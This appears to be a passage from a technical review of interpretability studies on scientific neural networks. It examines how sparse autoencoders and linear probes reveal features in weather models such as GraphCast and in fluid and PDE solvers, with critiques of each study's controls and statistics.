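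The study also found that some information is spread across the vector, where a linear probe can easily extract it but no single feature captures it. A linear probe distinguished events with large errors from those with small errors with an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.787 for a classifier that used five simple measurements of the event. But no single feature passed the study's tests for predicting the error. Linear probes also recovered part of an event's shape, which no single feature did.

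PolarBERT carries information that its output doesn't need, probably because of how it was trained. Its developers first trained it to fill in missing detector readings and to predict the total light in an event, and only later to find directions. A probe could read the total light almost perfectly before that last stage, with an R² of 0.997 (where 1 is a perfect prediction), and still reached 0.960 afterwards. Aurora has a similar history, with pretraining on many kinds of data followed by fine-tuning, so we should expect it to retain unneeded information too.

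The result also supports Harding's decision to define use relative to a task, because the same feature in the same vector was irrelevant to one output and important to another. Weather models have many outputs, and a direction in GraphCast could affect surface humidity but not the wind at 500 hPa. An experimenter who measured only the average error over all 227 outputs might miss the effect.

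## Sparse features found in weather models

To train a probe, a researcher must first choose a quantity and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from the latent vectors alone, and the researcher then works out what each direction responds to and names it. This can reveal quantities that nobody thought to look for, but the researcher may give a direction the wrong name.

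### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

MacMillan and Ouellette trained their autoencoders on GraphCast's latent state after block 8, halfway through the processor. Each training example is the vector v of 512 numbers at one mesh node. In the version they analysed most closely, the autoencoder first subtracts a constant vector b and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. This gives 4,096 scores, one for each feature:

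a = W_enc(v − b)

It then keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the other 4,064 to zero, a step called TopK:

α = TopK(a)

Finally, it tries to rebuild the original vector from the 32 numbers that remain:

v̂ = W_dec α + b

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is b plus 32 directions, each multiplied by its activation. All directions have length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could double a direction's length and halve its activation without changing the reconstruction, and the size of an activation would mean little.

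The earlier example had a latent state of two numbers, with the directions (0.6, 0.8) for cyclones and (0.8, −0.6) for sea ice. Here, an autoencoder has those two features and a third, (1, 0), for moist air, but can activate only one at a time. Its b is zero, and its encoder scores each feature by multiplying v by the feature's direction. A node with only a cyclone of strength 2 has v = (1.2, 1.6). The scores are 2 for the cyclone, 0 for ice and 1.2 for moist air, which is absent but scores above zero because its direction overlaps with the cyclone's. TopK removes the moist air score, and the reconstruction 2 × (0.6, 0.8) is exact. If the node also has ice of strength 0.5, then v = (1.6, 1.3). The cyclone still scores highest, so the reconstruction is again (1.2, 1.6). It omits the ice, which gives a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25.

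Training adjusts the matrices and b to reduce this error, with one addition:

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + (1/32) ‖(v − v̂) − e‖²

The second term deals with dead features, which the autoencoder does not use. MacMillan and Ouellette count a feature as dead if it has not been among the highest scores for the last five million vectors, equivalent to about a month of weather. The vector e is an attempt to reconstruct what the first pass missed using only the 512 highest-scoring dead features, which gives them a chance to become useful.

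Increasing the number of active features, k, lowers the reconstruction error but leaves more features to interpret at each node. With 512 independent directions active, an autoencoder could reproduce any vector exactly without making it easier to interpret. MacMillan and Ouellette tried values of k from 16 to 256 and dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features. The error fell roughly as a power law in k, with no clear point at which to stop increasing it. In the sparsest autoencoders, dictionary size had no measurable effect on the error, though some of these autoencoders never used all their features. The choice of 32 active features out of 4,096 is therefore a practical one, and other settings would divide the latent state differently.

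Training also takes a lot of data. MacMillan and Ouellette collected 2.39 billion vectors from each block using 40 years of weather, and the loss levelled off only with at least 20 years of data. The autoencoder receives each vector separately, with no information about the node's location, its neighbours or the previous time step, so if the map of a feature shows a compact patch that moves with a storm, that pattern comes from GraphCast's latent state.

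Sparse autoencoders had already produced interpretable features in much smaller geophysical networks. *Leveraging sparse autoencoders to reveal interpretable features in geophysical models* (King, Pettersen and colleagues, 2025) studied simple networks with few enough inputs to count how many each neuron was sensitive to. The autoencoder reduced the average number of inputs by 33%. In a network that classifies precipitation, some features matched the temperature and fall-speed thresholds that separate rain from snow. In another that estimates snowfall rates, features matched particle concentration and vertical structures in the radar signal. Counting inputs is not practical in GraphCast, where thousands of weather values feed into every latent vector, so researchers mostly have to rely on maps and time series.

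### The catalogue for GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette sorted through 4,096 features by averaging each one's activation over the globe at every time step and looking for regular cycles. They found peaks at half a day, a day, half a year and a year. The half-day cycle arises because a feature that is active by day over one side of the planet is active over the other side 12 hours later. Similarly, the half-year cycle arises because a feature for winter winds can appear in the north in January and in the south in July.

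| Feature | Where and when it is active | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | very dry land, early morning | surface heating |
| 3103 | ocean basins, early morning | none given |
| 3614 | the tropical rain belt | high rainfall |
| 2359 | dry regions, especially over oceans | low rainfall |
| 356 | rain forests of the Amazon, Africa and Indonesia, by day | rain forest |
| 655 | deserts, shifting with the seasons | surface heating |
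| 1710 and 1437 | the Arctic and the Antarctic | sea ice |
| 3243 | storms in all major ocean basins | tropical cyclones |
| 1820 | long bands of moving moist air | atmospheric rivers |

Features 3614 and 2359 are near-opposites. A single direction could represent both wet and dry conditions with positive and negative values, but TopK keeps only the highest scores and discards strongly negative ones, so the autoencoder needs a separate feature for each end of the scale. The number of features connected with a quantity therefore depends partly on the method.

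A daily or seasonal cycle in a feature is by itself weak evidence that the model learned it, because GraphCast receives the time of day and the time of year as inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette found similar cycles in an untrained copy of the model. Features that follow particular weather are more informative, because that weather does not repeat on a schedule.

MacMillan and Ouellette named most of these features by looking at their maps. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used a more systematic procedure on the same autoencoder. For each feature, they calculated how far various ERA5 fields departed from their global averages at the nodes where the feature was active. If the air at those nodes was rising unusually fast, for example, "ascent" became the candidate label. They then repeated the calculation with the feature's map shifted east or west in 127 ways.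 The shifts preserve the map's size, shape and latitude but break its connection with the weather. The best label has to fit the true position better than the shifted ones, and it has to fit clearly better than the next best label.

On artificial data with no real connection, this procedure still labelled 2.7% of features, which would be about 110 in a dictionary of 4,096. Gu and Last also used only four labels for their later experiments: vorticity, humidity, ascent and wind shear. A feature that responds to a front or a jet stream could only get one of these labels or none. Gu and Last describe the labels as statistical associations, which do not establish that a feature represents the quantity it is labelled with.

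### Features locked to the mesh

Some of GraphCast's features follow the model's mesh instead of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette noticed that the average activation of these features traced the triangles from which the designers built the mesh. This is probably because nodes differ in how many neighbours they have. About three quarters of the nodes come from the last round of subdivision and have six neighbours each. A node from an early round keeps its long edges and gains new ones in every later round, so it can have as many as 36 neighbours. Two nodes in identical weather can therefore have quite different latent vectors. The autoencoder treats all nodes as equivalent, so it has to use some features to represent this difference.

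Gu and Last turned this observation into a test. They rotated the input weather around the globe and checked whether each feature's pattern stayed on the same nodes or moved with the weather:

s = (correlation with the original pattern) − (correlation with the rotated pattern)

A feature tied perfectly to the mesh would score close to 1, and one that follows the weather would score close to −1. Gu and Last required a score of at least 0.5 for all five rotations they tried, from 45 to 270 degrees, and six features met this standard.

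When Gu and Last set one of the six features to zero throughout a two-day forecast, the global error in the height of the 500 hPa surface rose by 1.50 m, or 19%, averaged over six starting dates in 2020. Removing a feature that follows the land and has similar coverage had almost no effect. Many mesh-locked features had smaller effects, especially those active at few nodes. Gu and Last conclude that a feature can be important to a forecast without having a recognisable physical meaning.

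This is right, but the experiment doesn't show what the feature does. The feature is active at the same nodes in all weather, so later blocks may rely on it only as a fixed offset. Removing that offset would damage the forecast even if the feature carried no information about the weather. One test would be to replace the feature with its average at each node. If the forecast barely changed, only the offset would matter. Gu and Last suggest that mesh-locked features help carry local signals to distant regions. Their preliminary test did not support this, since removing one such feature barely changed the effects of amplifying a vorticity feature.

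### Sea ice as a hard case

Two features in the catalogue follow the extent of sea ice through the year, feature 1710 in the Arctic and feature 1437 in the Antarctic. MacMillan and Ouellette compared both with satellite-based records from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. GraphCast neither receives sea ice as an input nor predicts it, so they suggest that the model must infer it. Doing so would help it predict how the air temperature will change over the next six hours, because ice insulates the air from the much warmer water below.

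The inference could be simple, though. In winter, the air over open water stays near the freezing point, while the air over ice can be tens of degrees colder. The physical model behind ERA5 accounts for sea ice, so the two-metre temperatures that GraphCast receives reflect where the ice is. A rule such as "over the sea and well below freezing" would pick out most of it. Such a feature might respond to cold surface air and match the ice record as a result.

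The time of year could also produce much of the fit. Arctic ice grows until about March and shrinks until about September, so anything that rises and falls with roughly the same timing will correlate with it. If the ice and another quantity both follow a yearly sine wave, their correlation is cos(30°), or about 0.87, even when one lags the other by a month.

MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they show only a correlation and that a fuller account would need causal analysis. Even without that analysis, unusual years could narrow the possibilities. In September 2012, Arctic ice shrank to a record low. A feature that represents ice should cover a smaller area then than in other Septembers, while a feature driven by the calendar would not. To rule out temperature, a researcher could check places where very cold air flows from land over open water. If the feature stays inactive there, GraphCast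 is distinguishing ice from cold air. Until someone runs these comparisons, the evidence better supports a feature for polar winter surface conditions than one for ice itself.

### What a cyclone score of 0.48 means

Tropical cyclones allow a stricter test than sea ice because they appear at irregular times and places. MacMillan and Ouellette used 2019 to 2021 data from a public dataset in which volunteers had outlined storms on weather maps. Each logistic probe used one feature's activation at a node to predict whether the node lay inside a cyclone. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48. Its activation followed individual storms, including Typhoon Hagibis in 2019 and Hurricane Ida in 2021.

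A score of 0.48 sounds mediocre, but cyclones are very rare at the level of single nodes. Written in counts, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the cyclone nodes found, FP the false alarms and FN the cyclone nodes missed. About one node in 10,000 is positive, which is around four of GraphCast's 40,962 nodes at a typical moment. In a million nodes, then, there are about 100 to find. A probe that finds 48 of them and raises 52 false alarms scores 96/200 = 0.48. So does one that finds 80 and raises about 153 false alarms. In either case, the probe correctly leaves out more than 999,700 nodes. For comparison, flagging every node gives an F1 of 0.0002.

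Many of the errors are probably at the edges of storms. When MacMillan and Ouellette transferred the outlines to the mesh, they counted partly covered nodes as negative. A storm may then have only a few positive nodes, and a feature that extends one node too far will produce several false alarms even though it detects the storm.

The rarity of cyclones also affects the comparison with single neurons, the best of which scored 0.01. That is about 50 times the score for flagging every node, though MacMillan and Ouellette call it essentially random. A neuron that flagged 70% of cyclone nodes and only 1% of all others would score 0.014, because 1% of the others is about 10,000 false alarms. Sparse features have an advantage here, since each is exactly zero at most nodes. Still, the autoencoder isolates cyclones far better than any single neuron does. A linear probe on all 512 neurons would be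 a more demanding comparison, because it would show how much of the available information about cyclones the feature captures.

The probe results also cannot show whether feature 3243 represents a cyclone or just strong vorticity at certain latitudes. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the second possibility, which is one reason they changed the feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida.

### One storm, many features

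Testing whether the same cyclone feature appears when training starts from different random numbers requires more than one autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five for each of GraphCast's 16 blocks, 80 in all. Each had 4,096 features, with 32 active, as before. The researchers compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, over 2,115 six-hourly time steps.

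They measured three properties. For position, they calculated the F1 score between the nodes where a feature is active and the area with winds of at least 34 knots, then took the median over all time steps. For intensity, they rescaled the storm's deepest pressure anomaly and the feature's highest activation within the storm to a 0–1 scale and took the difference. For pressure structure, they calculated the rank correlation between the feature's activation and the depth of the pressure anomaly around the storm.

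In their main autoencoder for block 8, the leading feature had a median F1 of 0.512 and a correlation with pressure structure of 0.644. The F1 is close to MacMillan and Ouellette's 0.48, but the two are not directly comparable, because the first is a median over time steps and the second is for a trained probe tested against hand-drawn outlines. The match also varied over a storm's life. The feature was weak and patchy while Hurricane Dorian was forming in August 2019, reached an F1 of 0.846 when the storm was mature, and faded near the end while the storm was still present. It seems to respond mainly to well-organised cyclones, rather than to everything the records class as a cyclone.

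To measure how widely a property is spread over the dictionary, Liu and colleagues used an effective number of features. If p_i is feature i's share of the total score for a property, then

N_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The effective number of features is 10 when ten features have equal shares of the score, and 1 when a single feature has the whole score. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. The overlap between position and pressure structure was narrower, at 4.38. Liu and colleagues describe the arrangement as distributed but partially bundled, meaning that no property belongs to a single feature, though some features match both the storm's position and its pressure structure.

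The four best features for position had F1 scores of 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154, and most of the rest were below 0.1. For the effective number to reach 18.5 with these scores, at least 59% of the total must come from features that score no more than 0.154 each. The latent state therefore has one fairly good cyclone detector and many features that overlap with cyclones a little, as a feature for heavy tropical rain would, rather than 18 good detectors.

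The figure for intensity, 703 features, is weaker still. Liu and colleagues count a feature if its rescaled activation is closer to the storm's intensity than a constant zero would be. The typical rescaled intensity is about 0.25, so a feature that stayed near 0.25 in every storm would easily pass this test without tracking intensity at all. The typical intensity would be a fairer baseline than zero, and many of the 703 features might fail against it.

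Across the five autoencoders for block 8, the leading feature's F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the next feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. The main autoencoder had the highest value on both measures. In another, the best feature for position was not the best for pressure structure. Finding a clean cyclone feature therefore depends partly on chance in training, and studies that train only one autoencoder may report an unusually good or bad feature. Feature numbers also have no meaning outside their own autoencoder. Feature 1710 is the Arctic ice feature in MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder but one of the four leading cyclone features in Liu and colleagues' main autoencoder.

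The overall pattern was more stable than the individual features. In all five autoencoders and at all 16 blocks, the leading position feature also correlated positively with pressure structure. Low pressure and the storm's position coincide in the atmosphere itself, so this correlation may reveal less about GraphCast than it appears to. Liu and colleagues say they cannot separate this physical link from how GraphCast encodes the storm or how the autoencoder divides the latent state.

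Their comparison across depth gives a clearer result about the model. At each block, they compared the same activation of the leading position feature with the cyclone's present position and its position six hours later. Up to block 7, the feature matched the present position at least as well as the later one. From block 8 onward, it matched the later position better, and the same change happened for pressure structure from block 9. The two positions are close together, since a cyclone moving at 5 m/s covers 108 km in six hours, about the distance between neighbouring nodes.

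For cyclones, the sparse features shift from representing current weather to representing future weather about halfway through the processor. Intensity showed no clear shift in either direction. Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoders for each block separately, so they could not follow one feature through the network to see which blocks shifted it.

### Atmospheric rivers and blocking

How much an autoencoder adds depends on the phenomenon. Atmospheric rivers are narrow bands that, according to Lam and colleagues, carry most of the water vapour that moves towards the poles across the mid-latitudes. Meteorologists measure their strength by the integrated vapour transport,

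IVT = (1/g) |∫ qV dp|

where q is humidity, V is the horizontal wind and the integral runs over the depth of the atmosphere. When MacMillan and Ouellette probed for these rivers, the best single neuron already had an F1 of 0.30, better than the best feature of one of their autoencoders and not far behind the others. They suggest that this is because rivers are so closely related to water vapour, which GraphCast has to represent anyway.

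MacMillan and Ouellette compared feature 1820 with moisture and moisture transport during an atmospheric river that reached the western United States in February 2019, and the feature followed transport more closely. This is more interesting than finding a feature for humidity, because transport is the product of wind and moisture. *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) studied these features further. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, it found that they track a river's intensity and persist through the depth of the processor. Liu and colleagues also note that earlier studies of GraphCast trained only one autoencoder per block, so it remains unclear how much these features would vary with the autoencoder's random initialisation.

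The same search failed for atmospheric blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place for days and diverts the usual westerly winds. None of MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoders had a feature with an F1 above 0.1 for blocking. One possible reason is that blocking is defined partly by how long it lasts, but GraphCast receives only two states, six hours apart. A block and a passing high can look much alike over six hours, and predicting the next step may not require distinguishing them.

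### Cheon's nonlinear autoencoder

Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, proposes a different explanation for such failures, which is that ordinary sparse autoencoders suit the atmosphere badly. Weather patterns often have thresholds. A block may form only once conditions pass a certain point, and its effects may level off once it has formed. A standard autoencoder nevertheless passes every feature's score h through the same function, known as ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Cheon's KAN-SAE instead learns a separate curve φ for each feature j, defined by nine adjustable numbers:

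standard: z_j = max(0, h_j)

KAN-SAE: z_j = φ_j(h_j)

The name comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shapes of such curves throughout the network. Cheon tested the idea on the last block of SONNY, a weather transformer with 20.5 million parameters and a grid spacing of 1.5 degrees. Both autoencoders had 1,024 features for latent vectors of 384 numbers and were trained on 500 days of data from 2016 and 2017.

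| Measure | KAN-SAE | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Features in use, out of 1,024 | 975 | 566 |
| Variance explained | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Strongly correlated pairs of features | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| Median number of days a feature was active, out of 53 | 51 | 1 |
| Distance of best feature from the June 2019 heatwave in Europe | 2° | 51° |
| Distance of best feature from Typhoon Mangkhut | 3° | 3° |

Cheon concludes that nonlinear activations are essential for interpreting weather models. The heatwave is the main example because it developed under a blocking high and the standard autoencoder's closest feature lay over the Middle East. When Cheon added the KAN-SAE feature's direction to the latent state, the forecast for Europe warmed by up to 1.42 K on average. This is good evidence that the direction affects temperature, but little evidence about whether the learned curves are useful, because the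 experiment doesn't use the curve that determines when the feature is active.

Nonlinear weather does not imply that a weather model stores its features nonlinearly, so it does not by itself justify these curves. The model's blocks are nonlinear, so a block can compute whether a threshold has been passed and store the answer along a single direction. Despite the paper's title, KAN-SAE also keeps linear superposition, because it still rebuilds each latent vector as a sum of fixed directions. It changes only how the autoencoder calculates the strength of each feature.

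The standard autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature, because it adds a learned constant to each feature's score before applying ReLU. With a constant of −3, for instance, the feature stays at zero until the rest of its score exceeds 3. The heatwave feature's curve stays near zero in ordinary weather and then rises steeply. A ReLU with a suitable constant comes close to this curve, although Cheon presents it as something a fixed ReLU can't express.

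The numbers of features in use are also hard to compare. Cheon counts a KAN-SAE feature as in use if the largest of its nine numbers is at least 1.4021, a cut-off chosen by inspecting their distribution, whereas a standard feature has to become active on real data. Nothing in particular makes a learned curve return exactly zero, which may be why the typical KAN-SAE feature was active on 51 of 53 days. Cheon infers from the 24% lower total activation that fewer features were active. But the total could equally be lower because many features were weakly active, and having so many active features would defeat the purpose of a sparse autoencoder.

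The most important missing comparison is with a TopK autoencoder. MacMillan and Ouellette had trouble with dead features when they penalized total activation, as Cheon does in both autoencoders, and had more success with TopK and its extra loss term. The standard autoencoder's 458 unused features may therefore be due more to the penalty than to the shape of ReLU. The heatwave result also comes from only one autoencoder of each kind. Given how much the leading cyclone feature varied among Liu and colleagues' five autoencoders, a standard autoencoder with a different random start might have found the heatwave too.

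## Sparse features found in solvers for fluids and other equations

In a simulated fluid, a researcher can calculate the true vorticity at every point and compare it with a feature. The researcher can also change one physical parameter and leave the rest alone, which nobody can do with the weather.

### Walrus and shear flow

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a TopK autoencoder on block 20 of Walrus's 40 blocks, using 112 shear-flow simulations from The Well. The autoencoder takes the 2,816 numbers that the block's spatial layer produces at each token and has eight times as many features (22,528), with 32 active at once. In each test, Walrus predicted one step ahead from six snapshots of the numerical simulation, so its errors never fed back into its input.

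The comparison covers three simulations. Simulation 50, the reference, has a Reynolds number of 10,000 and a Schmidt number of 0.2. Simulation 3 has the same Reynolds number and a Schmidt number of 0.1, and simulation 56 has a Reynolds number of 50,000 and a Schmidt number of 0.1.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked the 22,528 features because there were too many to inspect by hand. At each time step, they summed each feature's activation over all 1,024 tokens, then calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the enstrophy of the flow. The highest correlation in the reference simulation was 0.85, for feature 11253. To estimate what correlations would arise by chance, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times, which gave a threshold of 0.30. They report that about 10% of all features passed this threshold in their text, but 6% in a figure caption, which puts the number between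 about 1,350 and 2,250. They conclude that enstrophy does not single out particular features very well.

### Why so many features correlate with enstrophy

Enstrophy behaves very simply in these simulations. In three dimensions, a flow can increase its enstrophy by stretching its vortices, but in two dimensions this is impossible. The Navier–Stokes equations then give

∂ω/∂t = −u·∇ω + νΔω

The first term on the right carries vorticity around without changing the integral of its square. In a periodic region with no outside force, only the effect of viscosity remains:

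d/dt ∫ω² dx = −2ν ∫|∇ω|² dx

The right side is never positive, so apart from numerical error the enstrophy falls from the first step to the last. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so correlating a feature with a quantity that always falls is the same as correlating it with the number of steps remaining. The enstrophy of a different simulation would give practically the same score.

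The ranking therefore finds features whose total activation declines steadily, for whatever reason. If a feature's total drifts from 10 to 6 during a simulation, with random fluctuations of about 1, its correlation with enstrophy will be about 0.75, even when the feature is unrelated to vorticity. Many features are likely to drift, because the flow starts as smooth columns and develops into whorls, so features that respond to the columns gradually activate less. Shuffling does not control for this, because it removes the trend.

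A second ranking supports this explanation. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used the rate of change of enstrophy instead, the best feature reached 0.50, just above that ranking's threshold of 0.48.

### Agreement that breaks down as the flow evolves

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald then mapped where the top features were active. For the ten features that ranked highest across all simulations, the maps for simulations 50 and 56 were very similar at time step 15. For example, feature 7090 was active in one set of columns in the flow, and feature 8245 in the columns between them. The maps were no longer similar at steps 40, 60 and 80. A feature's pattern could change completely between time steps, and whorls of similar shape did not reliably activate the same features. In simulation 3, even the features chosen for that simulation formed no coherent pattern.

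Some of the early agreement probably arises because the flows themselves are similar. At step 15, both still consist largely of columns, so Walrus receives similar inputs and should produce similar latent states. Instabilities then amplify the differences between the flows, so maps at the same time step need not keep matching. The starting arrangement of the layers may matter more here than the Reynolds and Schmidt numbers, since simulations 50 and 56 differ in both numbers yet agree better than 50 and 3, which share a Reynolds number. The result for whorls is harder to explain this way because it compares similar structures instead of equal times, but it relies on judging maps by eye.

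Rosenfeld and Sonnewald suggest two causes for the breakdown. One is that Walrus smooths the flow too much, which would leave less structure for features to respond to later on. But smoothing cannot build up from step to step in this experiment, because every prediction starts from simulated snapshots. In simulation 50, Walrus's output is also too rough at small scales, with too little energy in structures about a fifteenth to an eighth of the domain's width and too much in smaller ones. Walrus might still blur the flow internally before block 20, but the output alone can't show whether it does.

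The other suggestion is that Walrus spreads its encoding of the later flow over many weakly active features. Each token can have only 32 active features, so the spreading would have to show up in other ways, such as a wider range of features across the 1,024 tokens or less accurate reconstruction of the late states. Researchers could easily measure both over time. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald add that neither cause applies in every case, since for some parameters the predicted flow is too localised instead of too diffuse. Their abstract links some output errors to changes in feature use, but the body of the paper calls the relationship unclear.

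The study examined one block with one autoencoder and ranked features by one quantity, so, as the paper acknowledges, the lack of stable structure may come from these methods and not from Walrus. The paper also warns that searching more than 20,000 features invites confirmation bias. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that Walrus has a feature for vorticity or enstrophy, but it is not good evidence that Walrus lacks one.

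### What a more specific test would need

A better test would compare maps instead of totals. Each token covers 8 by 16 grid points, so a researcher can average ω² over those points and check whether a feature is active where this average is high. The region is periodic, so the shifted maps that Gu and Last used as a control for GraphCast would also work here.

Local comparisons can also separate quantities that have identical totals. The strain rate S measures how fast the flow stretches a small blob of fluid. In a periodic incompressible flow,

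∫ω² dx = 2 ∫S² dx

so a feature for strain would match the total enstrophy just as well as one for vorticity. On a map they differ, because rotation dominates in the core of a vortex and stretching dominates between vortices. Feature 4206, one of the ten that ranked highest across all simulations, was active between areas of high enstrophy. It is clearly not a feature for local enstrophy, despite its rank.

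A researcher could also test the labels by choosing and labeling features at some Reynolds numbers, then checking the labels at others. Varying the Schmidt number is even more useful, because the dye in these simulations doesn't affect the velocity. Two simulations with the same starting flow and Reynolds number but different Schmidt numbers have the same vorticity at every point and moment, so a vorticity feature should have the same map in both. If the maps differ, the feature responds at least partly to the dye.

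### Flow past a cylinder

Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features with local vorticity. They studied MeshGraphNets, a graph surrogate that predicts fluid velocity at the nodes of an irregular mesh. The fluid flows past a cylinder, and vortices are shed alternately from the cylinder's two sides. Hu and Liu trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the network's 128-number vectors at each node, taken just before the decoder.

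They kept the features with the highest variance, summed their activations at each node, and selected the nodes with the highest sums. They then checked how many of the selected nodes were among the 10% with the strongest vorticity.

| Method of selecting nodes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, chosen by variance | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Sparse features, chosen by entropy | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
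| Length of the original latent vector | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Random nodes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The ratio of recall to precision shows that each method selected about three quarters as many nodes as there were to find, so even a perfect selection would have scored only 0.85. Against that maximum, 0.60 is fairly good, but most of that success doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Taking the nodes with the longest latent vectors scores 0.55, the same as the entropy version, although Hu and Liu write that every version of their method beats the baselines.

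The score also applies to a sum over many features, so it can't show that any one of them represents vorticity. It also doesn't separate vorticity from location. Fluid sticks to solid surfaces, which makes vorticity strong along the cylinder and the walls at all times, and the network receives each node's type (fluid, wall, inflow or outflow) as an input. The first 20 nodes Hu and Liu selected lay on the cylinder. With 85, the selection spread to the walls, the inlet and the outlet, and it filled the wake, where the vortices are, only with 300. This order suggests features for boundaries contribute a lot. A useful baseline would be each node's vorticity averaged over time, which contains no information about where the vortices are at a given moment.

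Changes over time provide better evidence that some features follow the vortices. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. Together, the two features identify the stage of vortex shedding, just as the sine and cosine that GraphCast receives identify the local time.

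Pairs like these can also be found without a sparse autoencoder, because almost everything in a regularly shedding wake oscillates in step with the vortices. Hu and colleagues ran the same search on principal components and on the original latent vectors. The sparse pairs were still the most useful for correcting the timing of a forecast, reducing its error by 26.1%, compared with 16.0% for principal components and 4.1% for the original vectors.

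### Autoencoders for functions

In all of these studies, the autoencoder works on a vector of fixed length at each node or token. This is awkward for neural operators, whose latent states are functions over a region that the user can sample on a coarse or a fine grid. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, define an autoencoder for this case. Each feature c has a pattern D_c, which is itself a function, and an activation z_c(s) that varies with the position s. The reconstruction places a copy of the pattern wherever the feature is active and adds up the copies:

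x̂(s) = Σ_c ∫ D_c(s − s′) z_c(s′) ds′

If D_c is the shape of a vortex and z_c has two sharp peaks, the reconstruction contains two vortices. The autoencoder computes the integral using Fourier transforms, which turn it into a multiplication at each frequency. It stores the patterns as a limited set of frequencies instead of grid values, so they can be used on any grid.

It also imposes sparsity twice. It first measures the overall size of each feature's activation function and keeps only the k features with the largest. Then, for each of those features, it keeps only the places where the activation is strongest.

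Tolooshams and colleagues tested this on a moving handwritten digit. As the digit moved, their autoencoder kept using the same features and changed where they were active, while a standard autoencoder, which treated the whole image as one vector, switched from feature to feature. Their autoencoder also still reconstructed images accurately on finer grids than it had trained on. The first advantage matters less for models such as GraphCast and Walrus, because researchers apply the same dictionary at every node of GraphCast and every token of Walrus, so a feature can already follow a moving storm. The new design would help more with patterns that extend over several tokens.

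This method has no results for physics yet. Tolooshams and colleagues trained on photographs, digits and synthetic signals, and left the internal states of neural operators for later work, although others cite the paper as interpretability work on neural operators. Because a limited set of frequencies favours smooth patterns, they expect the method to do worse on data with abrupt jumps, which would make shock waves a difficult case.

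### PhysSAE and physics-informed networks

Unlike all of these solvers, which take a flow field as input, a physics-informed network takes coordinates, usually a position x and a time t, and returns the solution u at that point. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained such networks on six test cases from five equations. Each network has five hidden layers of 128 neurons. The autoencoders have 512 features each and take the last hidden layer's output h as input.

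They compared each feature's activation over x and t with quantities such as the solution's size, gradient and rate of change. The table gives the best match for each case. The footprint is the fraction of the domain that contains 80% of the change in u when they remove the feature. The last column is that footprint minus the average footprint of ten features with similar activity but no link to the quantity. They hoped for negative values, which mean that removing the matched feature changes u over a smaller area.

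| Equation | Error of network | Best match | Correlation | Footprint | Footprint minus controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.5% | gradient | 0.85 | 0.165 | −0.025 |
| Burgers (forms a shock) | 21% | size of u | 0.79 | 0.374 | +0.005 |
| Allen–Cahn (two phases with sharp boundaries) | 93% | u | 0.68 | 0.476 | +0.043 |
| Convection at speed 1 | 27% | x − t | 0.84 | 0.366 | +0.049 |
| Convection at speed 30 | 95% | x − 30t | 0.94 | 0.373 | +0.125 |
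| Schrödinger (a moving wave packet) | 12% | size of the wave | 0.88 | 0.179 | −0.013 |

The most striking of these high correlations is with x − 30t in the convection equation. The solution depends only on this quantity because a pattern moves at constant speed without changing shape. Patil and colleagues infer that the network learned this even though its solution was almost entirely wrong. But if x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, 30t varies far more than x, and the correlation between x − 30t and −t is 0.998. A feature that responds to time alone would match just as well, and time is one of the network's two inputs. At speed 1, x − t still has a correlation of 0.89 with x. A better test would check whether the feature stays constant along lines of constant x − 30t.

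For the heat equation, features of h would match the network's own output u almost automatically, because u is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Patil and colleagues therefore calculated the physical quantities from independent reference solutions, but this changes little when the network is accurate, because its output is then nearly the same as the reference. Their statistical control shuffles the points of the physical field, which destroys its smoothness, so almost any two smooth functions of x and t would pass. An untrained network would have been a stronger control.

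Their interventions add less than they seem to. Removing feature k subtracts its activation z_k times its direction d_k from h. Since u is a weighted sum of h, with weights w, the change in u is

Δu(x, t) = z_k(x, t) × (w·d_k)

The factor in brackets is the same number everywhere, so the effect has exactly the shape of the feature's activation, whether or not the feature has any physical meaning. The footprint therefore mainly measures how localised the activation is. This also explains why sparse features have smaller footprints than principal components (0.32 against 0.59 on average), whose activations are rarely zero.

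The controls that compare features with one another mostly count against the claim. Patil and colleagues define a positive value in the last column as a sign that the control features are more localised, and four of the six values are positive, yet they describe these values as an advantage for the chosen features. They also write that the autoencoder has the smallest footprint in all six cases, but a simpler sparse dictionary, which allows negative activations, has a smaller one for Burgers, Allen–Cahn and fast convection.

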